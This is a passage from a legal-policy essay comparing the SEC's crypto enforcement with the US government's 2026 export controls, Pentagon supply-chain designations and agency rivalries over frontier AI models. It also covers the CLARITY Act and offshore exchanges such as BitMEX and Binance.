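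The comparison is good but incomplete. A rival who distils a model gains some of its abilities, even without learning any of its weights, and those abilities are what the government wants to keep from its adversaries. This is a reason to change the definition of a release, but Commerce had not changed it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the Commerce Department's legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop an item on the control lists. That would avoid the problem of release, because the customer receives the answer. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce didn't make this argument. It imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and named no controlled item that their answers might help build.

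Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely. The government had no obviously better law available. It could have put the models on a control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the AI diffusion rule, which would have created the category for model weights. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia, but Congress has barred the president from using them to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

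The essay's objections mostly concern the regulations as they stood in June 2026. Congress seems to have accepted that Commerce can define deemed exports, so the department could perhaps have amended its definition to cover online access to powerful models. That general rule would have applied to every developer, and each could have read it beforehand.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, challenged the order by suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June. The company argued in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use the model, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, and that the model and its answers were informational materials (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, according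 to The Next Web (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again. Diana Shutzer, a Spencer Fane lawyer who represented Legion, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), but no judge ruled on that question.

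Legion would have had a hard case even if the controls had stayed in place. Congress exempted the department's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public comment and the ordinary route to judicial review. Coinbase could use that Act to make the SEC explain why it would not write crypto rules, but a company challenging an export order usually has to show a more serious fault, such as that the department acted outside its statute or violated the Constitution.

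### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the order by saying that Anthropic had declined a reasonable request to fix the model or withdraw it. An unnamed senior official gave a similar account in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming the company's "recklessness" and its unwillingness to address the government's concerns. By these accounts, the order was a last resort. Anthropic says that officials showed it one narrow weakness and that the episode was a misunderstanding. Neither side has published the exchanges that would show who is right.

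The government can also argue that it had to act before anyone proved the model was dangerous. Hoefer, a lobbyist who specialises in AI, says a government can restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or it can restrict any model that has a sensitive ability. Anthropic relied on the first approach when it said other models could find the same flaws. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so a government that followed the second approach consistently would have to restrict most of them.

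The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judged the order against four principles of the rule of law. The first is publicity, meaning that people can find out what the rules are. Anthropic announced the order, and the government confirmed it only afterwards, through an official who spoke to Bloomberg. Secrecy makes some sense when Commerce is stopping a shipment to one suspicious buyer, whom a public notice might tip off, but much less when millions of customers lose a product and want to know why.

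On prospectivity, which is close to fair notice, Cato complained that nobody had seen the order coming. Sacks's account weakens that complaint, since a company that has refused a request to withdraw its model knows that the government is unhappy. But the company would not have known that export law applied to its chatbot, and its competitors would have had even less warning.

Cato's doubts about legality are similar to those in the Harvard Law Review essay. Cato also argued that if the administration thought advanced hacking skills justified requiring a licence, it should have sent letters to the other companies whose models had them. Just Security also asked why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that this was connected with the company's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Anthropic's alleged refusal to cooperate could explain the difference in treatment. Just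 Security argued that Commerce could have ended the speculation by stating publicly what the threat was, what a developer had to do about it and whether other models were likely to have the same problem.

Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing by outside experts, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes. The government could already do some of that testing. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with the major developers. But the government had no published standard setting out which test results lead to which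 restrictions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The earlier dispute was over the terms for military use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

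Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave it three days to drop them. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply things the country needs. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger and an indispensable supplier.

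After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two statutes, and courts in different cities had to review them. The Yale Journal on Regulation noted that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

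One of the statutes, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems through foreign suppliers. It covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert such a system. Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked this designation and the related orders on 26 March. The government appealed, according to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (2026). Lin issued her final ruling in August (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

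The Pentagon had justified the designation in a four-page memo that a senior official, Emil Michael, wrote after Hegseth had announced it. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government then relied instead on the risk that the company would deliver a poisoned update. Lin found no evidence that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, which the statute requires it to do. The day after the formal designation, Michael had also emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

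Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She set the designation aside and permanently blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from other companies.

The designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, survived. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it in April and upheld it two to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the reasoning. The majority read this statute as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs, whatever the motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains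 a new version, and that the Pentagon could not be expected to use an old version forever. It found no retaliation, because Anthropic had lost the business for refusing a contract term. It also held that the Pentagon could act first and hear the company's objections later.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", listed alongside words like "sabotage", had to mean something deceptive, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She also pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. Her concern seems justified, because every frontier developer shapes its models through training, and the majority's reading could cover any of them.

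The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, which use different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute in her case. They conflict on whether the government retaliated, much as Judges Torres and Rakoff had disagreed on what buyers of tokens could expect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, but it had not decided by 20 November.

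### Consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices under the FTC Act, which dates from 1914. Most of its AI cases have been about advertising. In September 2024 it announced a settlement in which DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. The company had promoted its chatbot as a robot lawyer without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. Such cases make little new policy, because companies already knew they had to be able to support their claims.

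The FTC went further with Rytr, whose writing tool could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The agency treated supplying such a tool as unlawful in itself, because customers could use it to produce fake reviews. Applied broadly, this theory would have made many developers of general-purpose models responsible for what their customers might write. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr in December 2025, after the change of administration.

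Private groups can also use existing law against AI developers without waiting for an agency. In November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The SEC similarly used legal memos and questionnaires from Ripple and Coinbase against them. If this evidence helps the nonprofits' case, AI companies will have a reason to talk less openly about risk.

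### How far the comparison with the SEC goes

In the SEC's crypto cases, the Commerce order and the Pentagon's designations, officials relied on a broad reading of a few words in a statute that doesn't mention the product. The disputed term was "investment contract" for tokens, "release" for online access to a model and "manipulate" for Anthropic's training of Claude. The SEC sued particular exchanges while others kept trading similar tokens, and Commerce restricted one developer while others kept offering models with similar capabilities. Neither agency had written a general rule explaining how the law applied to the rest of the industry.

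The government also bargained with Anthropic, as the SEC did with crypto companies. Like the SEC's settlements, Anthropic's commitments of 30 June may show other companies what the government wants. But they are vague, and a competitor could follow all of them without learning whether its next model would need a licence.

The SEC accused companies of having already broken the law, while Commerce imposed a new requirement for the future. Commerce also acted before harm occurred, but this only partly distinguishes it from the SEC, since Judge Bibas saw no evident victims in the SEC's suits against exchanges. Anthropic paid no fine, and the fair notice argument in the crypto cases was about punishment for past conduct, so it would have given the company little help. Anthropic's stronger complaint was that it lost the use of its product without first getting a proper hearing.

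The order also worked far faster than a lawsuit. The SEC had to persuade a judge before Coinbase lost anything in court, and the exchange stayed open throughout the case. Anthropic had to obey within hours, and anyone who objected had to sue while the models were offline. This speed is the main appeal for a government that fears an imminent attack. It also makes mistakes more harmful to everyone who depends on the product, because the damage comes before any independent review.

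Other companies could learn more from the SEC's lawsuits than from Commerce's letter to Anthropic. The SEC's complaints were public, and judges published long opinions on the Howey test, even if they disagreed. Commerce meant its letter to stay private, and it withdrew the licence requirement before a court ruled on it. The next developer to receive such a letter will face almost the same legal uncertainty as Anthropic did.

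Whether these actions count as regulation by enforcement depends on whether one stresses "regulation" or "enforcement". The FTC's case against Rytr fits the term well, because the agency used an accusation against one company to announce a new theory of what the law prohibits. The Commerce order fits less well. The department imposed a new licence requirement, normally a tool of ex ante regulation, on a single company. It brought no case and enforced no existing duty. The Pentagon's designations differ from both, because Hegseth stated a general policy on AI contracts in January before using a security law against the supplier that would not accept it.

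Hoefer nevertheless sees the familiar pattern in the export order, in which each decision becomes a precedent, the precedents start to work like a rule, and the government ends up with a policy it never put out for comment. That describes the risk fairly, but one order that lasted 18 days is not yet a policy. "Regulation by individual order" would be a more accurate name for what Commerce did. The distinction also affects the remedy. Crypto companies mainly wanted to know what the law required before the SEC penalised them. An AI developer facing an order like this one also needs to know which test results would trigger it, what it would have to fix, and who would hear its objections before its customers lost access.

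## Disputes over which agency is in charge

Crypto companies often faced two federal regulators, because the CFTC claimed authority over many of the tokens named in SEC lawsuits. The agencies disagreed for years, and neither Congress nor the courts settled the dispute. Several parts of the federal government now also compete for authority over frontier AI, but no statute puts any of them in charge.

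### Securities, commodities and the gap between them

The Commodity Exchange Act defines commodities to include wheat, oil and almost anything else on which people trade futures contracts, except onions and cinema box office receipts. A token can therefore be a commodity and also part of a securities offering. People who ask whether a token is "a security or a commodity" usually want to know whether securities law applies to it, because that decides who regulates the exchange that lists it.

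If securities law applies, the exchange has to register with the SEC. If it doesn't, the CFTC regulates futures and other derivatives based on the token but has much less power over the spot market, where people buy the token itself for immediate delivery. The CFTC can sue a spot exchange for fraud or price manipulation, but it cannot make the exchange register, keep customers' money separate from its own or admit inspectors. These limits matter little for wheat, where the spot buyers are mostly businesses such as mills, but in crypto the public trades on the spot market. State licences, such as New York's, cover part of the gap, but no federal agency supervises an exchange that lists only commodity tokens the way the SEC supervises a stock exchange.

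The two agencies had fought over new products before. In 1989 a federal appeals court had to decide which of them regulated "index participations", contracts that tracked a basket of shares. Judge Frank Easterbrook compared the task to deciding "whether tetrahedrons belong in square or round holes". The court ruled that the CFTC did, and the stock exchanges that had just begun trading the contracts had to stop.

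Congress could merge the SEC and the CFTC but never has, partly because the banking committees oversee the SEC, the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC, and neither group has much reason to give up its agency. The agriculture committees have this role because futures trading in the United States began with grain.

### Ether

For years, it was unclear whether the SEC or the CFTC had authority over ether. In 2018, William Hinman of the SEC said that ether did not appear to be a security, and in 2019 the CFTC's chairman called it a commodity. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange launched ether futures in 2021 under the CFTC's supervision alone. That arrangement made sense only if ether was not a security, because the two agencies must jointly regulate futures on a single security.

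In September 2022 the Ethereum network changed how it confirms transactions, and holders now lock up their coins to help run the network and earn rewards. Gensler suggested that such coins might be securities under the Howey test. The following March, New York's attorney general sued KuCoin, a foreign exchange, and alleged that ether was a security. That same month, CFTC chairman Rostin Behnam told senators that it was a commodity. In April the chairman of a House committee pressed Gensler to say which it was, and he would not answer. KuCoin settled with New York before a judge could rule. Three months later the CFTC sued KuCoin, alleging that ether was a commodity.

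The agencies answered jointly on 17 March 2026, in an interpretation that Holland & Knight (2026) describe as the SEC's biggest step away from regulation by enforcement up to that point. It sorts digital assets into commodities, collectibles, tools, payment stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar) and securities. Only the last group, which excludes ether and Ripple's XRP, remains under securities law. But future commissioners can withdraw an interpretation far more easily than Congress can repeal a statute. Calling ether a commodity also doesn't give the CFTC any new power over the exchanges where people buy it.

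### *SEC v. Wahi*

Ishan Wahi, a product manager at Coinbase, knew which tokens the exchange was about to list, and a token's price usually jumped when Coinbase announced a listing. According to the SEC, he tipped off his brother and a friend, who bought at least 25 different tokens before the announcements and made more than $1.1 million.

On 21 July 2022 federal prosecutors charged all three men with wire fraud. That crime covers schemes to cheat people out of any kind of property, so the prosecutors did not need to classify the tokens. The SEC brought its own case the same day. Its insider trading rules apply only to securities, so it had to allege that at least some of the tokens the men traded were securities, and it named nine.

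Within hours, Caroline Pham, a CFTC commissioner who later became the agency's acting chairman, publicly called the suit "a striking example of 'regulation by enforcement'". She warned that the SEC's allegations could have consequences far beyond the case, and wanted the regulators to work together and settle such questions through public rulemaking. Officials rarely criticise another agency's lawsuit so openly, but this one affected the CFTC's own jurisdiction. If those nine tokens were securities, many similar ones probably were too, and the exchanges that listed them fell under the SEC's authority.

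The Wahi brothers pleaded guilty to the criminal charges, went to prison and settled with the SEC. The friend, Sameer Ramani, never appeared in court. In March 2024 a judge in Seattle entered a default judgment against him and held that the tokens he had traded were investment contracts. In a default judgment, the court accepts the facts in the complaint because the defendant has not contested them. The SEC therefore faced no defence when it won this ruling on tokens bought through an exchange, the issue that had divided Judges Torres and Rakoff. Prosecutors had already punished the insider trading without needing such a ruling.

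### Two lawsuits, or no supervisor

A large exchange could face lawsuits from both agencies at once. The CFTC sued Binance in March 2023, ten weeks before the SEC did. The CFTC's complaint called BUSD, a Binance-branded stablecoin, a commodity, while the SEC's alleged that Binance had sold it as a security. Both could have been right, because the legal definition of a commodity is so broad, but that would not have helped a company work out where to register. A judge dismissed the SEC's claim about BUSD in June 2024.

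Spot customers had the opposite problem. When FTX failed, it owned LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that the CFTC supervised. LedgerX stayed solvent and its customers' money was intact, while customers of FTX's main exchange lost access to billions of dollars. LedgerX was a much smaller business with a different product, so the contrast is at most weak evidence that CFTC supervision protected its customers. It still gave Behnam a good argument when he asked Congress for power over spot exchanges.

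Companies also lobbied for the regulator they preferred. In 2021 Coinbase proposed a new federal agency for digital assets. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, backed a 2022 Senate bill that would have given the spot market to the CFTC, which has about one-sixth of the SEC's budget. Critics quoted in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) think the industry favours the CFTC because it expects less scrutiny from a smaller agency. Crypto executives deny this. They also have a more respectable reason, since almost any company would want a different regulator after the SEC had told it that much of its business was illegal. Congress could address the critics' concern by giving the CFTC more money and staff as well as new duties.

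### The CLARITY Act

Congress tried to divide authority between the SEC and the CFTC with the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which the House passed on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, according to The Lobby News' *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. Under the House version, spot exchanges, brokers and dealers would register with the CFTC if they dealt in "digital commodities" (roughly, tokens whose value comes from the use of a blockchain). The SEC would oversee developers who sold tokens to raise money. Its role would shrink once a blockchain was "mature", meaning that no person or group controlled it, so the same token might need a different regulator as its network grew.

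In the Senate, the old division between committees slowed the market structure legislation. The Agriculture Committee's leaders published a draft on the CFTC's powers in November 2025 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Updates on Market Structure Legislation*). The Banking Committee approved its own version by 15 votes to 9. Republicans did not merge the two texts until July 2026 (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026, *Senate Releases Updated Clarity Act Text*). The merged text ran to more than 600 pages.

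PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) reported that by then Congress had largely agreed on how to divide crypto between the SEC and the CFTC but was stuck on ethics and stablecoins. President Trump's family owns crypto businesses, and Democrats wanted to limit how much he and other officials could profit from crypto while in office. A 2025 law stops stablecoin issuers from paying interest, but crypto platforms could offer their customers similar rewards. *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote* (Ostroff and Sommerfield, 2026) explains that the American Bankers Association and others urged senators to close that loophole. Many Democrats also thought the bill too lenient and worried that companies would escape securities law by issuing tokens that worked like shares. Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of the bill's main supporters, insisted that the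 text already covered anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security".

On 15 September the Senate voted on whether to begin debating the bill, a step that required 60 votes. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) records 49 votes in favour and 50 against, though some news reports reverse the figures. All the Democrats who voted and four Republicans opposed the motion, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). International Business Times' *The CLARITY Act Stalled In The Senate* (2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a Republican, changed his vote so that supporters could ask the Senate to reconsider.

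The Senate had not voted on the bill again by 1 December, and the bill will die if it does not pass by 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) thinks a Democratic rewrite is more likely than passage before the deadline, and cites reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill with more protection for investors. Meanwhile, the SEC and the CFTC have begun writing crypto rules under their existing powers.

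The bill failed after Congress had mostly settled the question that prompted it. Once a bill becomes the main legislation for an entire industry, people with other grievances about that industry try to get them addressed in it. A bill to choose a federal regulator for AI could easily draw in disputes over copyright, children's safety and data centres in the same way.

### Who oversees frontier AI

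Federal and state bodies have already acted on frontier AI, or claimed a role in it, with very different powers.

| Body | What it can do | Its part so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's export bureau | Require export licences | Restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI | Test models if the developer agrees | Evaluates frontier models before release |
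| Pentagon | Choose suppliers and label one a security risk | Designated Anthropic under two statutes |
| Treasury | Impose sanctions, which cover some cloud services | Its secretary, Scott Bessent, has encouraged some oversight |
| White House science office and national cyber director | Advise the president and coordinate agencies | Accepted a larger role in running CAISSI |
| White House task force | Recommend policy to the president | Began work in October 2026 |
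| Federal Trade Commission | Sue over unfair or deceptive practices | Brought cases over DoNotPay's and Rytr's AI tools |
| States | Pass their own laws and sue under consumer law | California and New York have written rules for frontier developers |

The Commerce Department has the strongest tools, since it runs both the export bureau and the testing centre. Its main rival is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led by Michael Kratsios. Axios reported in September that the two were competing for influence over AI policy (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*). One source described the science office as "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. At an international summit that week, Kratsios led the first day's programme and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the second. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news",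 and Kratsios told reporters that they were "one team".

The disagreement affects developers. At the time of the summit, the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some frontier models before release but had not published it. Officials were still debating whether to create an industry-funded regulator and what should replace the AI diffusion rule. A developer could therefore follow every published federal requirement and still not know how the government would decide whether to object to its next model.

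In October Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, over the competing groups. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI, under an executive order described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent among the members. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and has seen a fight over jurisdiction before, as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it published the DAO Report and sued Ripple.

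The task force has 120 days to bring together people who disagree about whether to regulate at all. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including Commerce's voluntary reviews of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow development and reduce competition. Michael also wrote the memo justifying one of the designations against Anthropic, so although he objects to general rules, he evidently does not object to severe action against a single company. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, too, prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

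Scott Kupor, the task force's co-chair, told Axios that fixed legislation might soon be out of date, and that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That would make sense for particular uses of AI. A banking regulator understands lending better than any AI agency would, and can check how a bank uses a model to approve loans. But under such a system, there might be no agency that examines the model itself before its release. Frontier developers could end up in the same position as spot crypto exchanges today, which deal with specialist regulators but have no federal supervisor of their own.

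Kupor and other officials think securities law could provide some of this oversight. They argue that if outside auditors report to a company's board, the legal consequences of misleading investors would discipline the company about as well as government oversight would. Roberta Karmel criticised the SEC for using disclosure law in a similar way against foreign bribery. Investors and the public also want different things from disclosure, and a company could truthfully tell its shareholders that its model was dangerous and still release it.

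### The testing centre

The testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has more relevant expertise than most of the bodies competing to direct it, but it cannot order a developer to do anything.

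The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Commerce hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of the centre's parent institute was also its acting director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

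Control of the centre is moving towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The administration then planned to move three senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

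Critics fear that political appointees will soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Supporters of the move think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A tester with direct access to the president can get a warning acted on quickly, but outsiders need published results to judge whether he ignored one. Moving the centre's experts out of Commerce could also separate the people who understand a model's risks from those who can require an export licence. Closer ties between testing and licensing might have prevented the dispute over Fable 5, or at least produced a written explanation.

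### The effort to override state laws

The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed.

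In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws. The order directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. It also directed the FTC to explain when a state law requiring changes to a model's truthful answers would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The order left some areas alone, including child safety.

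Supporters of pre-emption reasonably object that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, even though voters in the other 49 states never chose them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or puts an unconstitutional burden on trade between states. The first argument is difficult because Congress has passed little AI law that a state law could conflict with. The Supreme Court weakened the second in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all of those pigs.

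Congress has declined to legislate, so the order tries to make national policy through lawsuits, much as the SEC did with crypto. The main difference is that the defendants are state governments, which can afford to fight a case to the end. If the lawsuits succeeded and Congress still passed nothing, developers would no longer be subject to the state rules and would still have no federal regulator.

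### A legal category and the president's ear

The SEC and the CFTC disagreed about how to interpret statutes. Each had its own law, budget and enforcement staff, and a court could in principle have decided which agency had jurisdiction over which tokens. This gave the dispute enough structure that Coinbase could hire lawyers to apply the Howey test, petition the SEC for a rule and appeal when the SEC's answer was inadequate, although this took years.

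Law plays a much smaller part in the federal dispute over AI. No statute lets an AI developer ask a court whether the testing centre should answer to Lutnick or to Kratsios, so no judge can decide it. The outcome depends on who understands the models and whom the president trusts. He could settle the dispute in an afternoon, which makes a long stalemate like the one over ether less likely, but he could also reverse himself the following week. AI developers therefore need to know which officials he favours, as well as predict how a court would read the law, as crypto exchanges had to.

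The difference between crypto and frontier AI is one of degree. Legal categories also matter when an agency acts against an AI developer, as in the arguments over "release" and "manipulate" in Anthropic's case. Presidents also influenced the crypto dispute, because they choose the chairmen of both the SEC and the CFTC. NPR notes that crypto regulation can change with control of the White House, and the SEC's shift from Gensler to Atkins is an example. A statute would help in both fields. For crypto, it mainly has to divide authority between two existing regulators, while for frontier AI, Congress would first have to create the power to regulate and then decide who should hold it.

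### When overlapping agencies help

Overlapping authority has advantages that companies answering to two regulators tend not to mention. A single agency may grow too close to the industry it supervises, or may fail to act. If another agency has authority over the same conduct, it can step in, and the industry has to win over both. But overlap also duplicates work and produces conflicting instructions, and each agency may leave a problem to the other.

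The Binance case is the best support for this argument in crypto. In November 2023, the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $2.7 billion to settle the CFTC's case. The SEC dropped its own suit in May 2025, after the change of administration. If the SEC had been the only regulator, no regulator would have obtained a penalty from Binance. The CFTC succeeded largely because its suit concerned derivatives, where its authority was clear. In the *Wahi* case, too, prosecutors could punish insider trading without waiting for anyone to classify a token.

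Overlapping authority helped much less in the spot market, where neither the SEC nor the CFTC had clear authority and both could say that Congress had to act. It also gave little protection against a change in political direction, since the new administration replaced the leaders of both agencies. A state provided the stronger check. In April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its suit against Coinbase, Oregon's attorney general sued the exchange under state securities law and said that states had to fill the gap. These are only a few cases, and Oregon's suit also brought back the uncertainty that Coinbase thought had ended.

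For frontier AI, a second federal agency is likely to be a weaker safeguard than it was for crypto. The heads of Commerce, the Treasury and the Pentagon all serve at the president's pleasure, so they are unlikely to keep pressing a developer he wants left alone. The president cannot dismiss a state attorney general, so pre-empting state law would remove the most independent of the overlapping regulators, even if it gave developers the single set of rules they want. Congress avoided this problem in its 1998 law on children's online privacy, which set a national standard and overrode inconsistent state rules but let state attorneys general enforce the federal standard.

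## Offshore companies and the reach of national law

Coinbase ran its main business from the United States, so whichever agency had authority over it could easily find it. Much of the crypto market was harder to reach. Binance never registered its main exchange with any US agency. Yet its share of trading on the world's centralised spot exchanges reached roughly 60 per cent in 2022, according to the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering.

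Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where to incorporate, operate or serve customers in order to fall under lighter rules, and a crypto exchange can do it cheaply. The founders register a company in a country with few requirements. Their terms of use exclude Americans, and their website blocks internet addresses that appear to be in the United States. An American customer can get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection seem to come from elsewhere. If the exchange never asks for identity documents, it can claim not to know that the customer is American. An effective block would keep the exchange outside most US rules. But American trading firms were among the industry's most valuable customers, so exchanges had a strong reason to let the block fail.

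### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed launched BitMEX in 2014 to sell crypto derivatives. Customers could take positions worth up to 100 times their stake. The founders registered the company in the Seychelles, where it never had any staff or operations, according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020). Hayes told investors in 2015 that they had picked the Seychelles because exchanges there needed no financial licence if they did all their business offshore. Fortune's *Giant cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX hit with criminal and civil money laundering charges* (2020) gives Hong Kong as BitMEX's main base, but the CFTC alleged that about half of the company's employees worked in the United States, including 56 in San Francisco.

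BitMEX said it had left the US market in 2015. The US Department of Justice's *Founders Of Cryptocurrency Exchange Plead Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Violations* calls that withdrawal a sham. Customers needed only an email address to open an account, and the CFTC counted at least 85,000 accounts with some link to the United States. Delo let one American keep trading because the customer was "famous in Bitcoin", and changed the customer's country in BitMEX's records.

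Prosecutors charged BitMEX's three founders and an early employee, Gregory Dwyer, in October 2020. Police arrested Reed in Massachusetts, but the others were abroad. According to ForkLog's *Former BitMEX executive agrees to extradition to the United States*, Delo surrendered in March 2021, Hayes flew from Singapore to Hawaii a few weeks later under an agreement with prosecutors, and Dwyer agreed to be extradited from Bermuda. The founders pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain controls against money laundering and agreed to pay $10 million each.

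BitMEX settled with the CFTC for $100 million in 2021. It pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2024 and was fined another $100 million in January 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025). Together, the two penalties were at most a fifth of the fees the CFTC said the company had earned by 2020.

### Binance

Changpeng Zhao, a Canadian, launched Binance in 2017 and long said that it had no headquarters. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) lists a Cayman Islands company and two Irish holding companies, one of which had owned at least 43 others. The order describes this "maze of corporate entities" as a deliberate way to hide who controlled the exchange and where it was.

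In June 2019 Binance changed its terms of use to exclude Americans. A few months later it claimed to be blocking US internet addresses, but visitors from those addresses could get past a pop-up window by clicking a button to say they were not American. Binance's own reports showed that about 20 per cent of its customers were in the United States in January 2020 and about 18 per cent that June. Zhao had staff replace "U.S." in parts of the customer database with "UNKWN".

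FinCEN's order explains why Binance was reluctant to let these customers go. High-volume "VIP" customers accounted for at least two-thirds of its trading in 2019, and a single American VIP accounted for 12 per cent of all its trading in October 2020.

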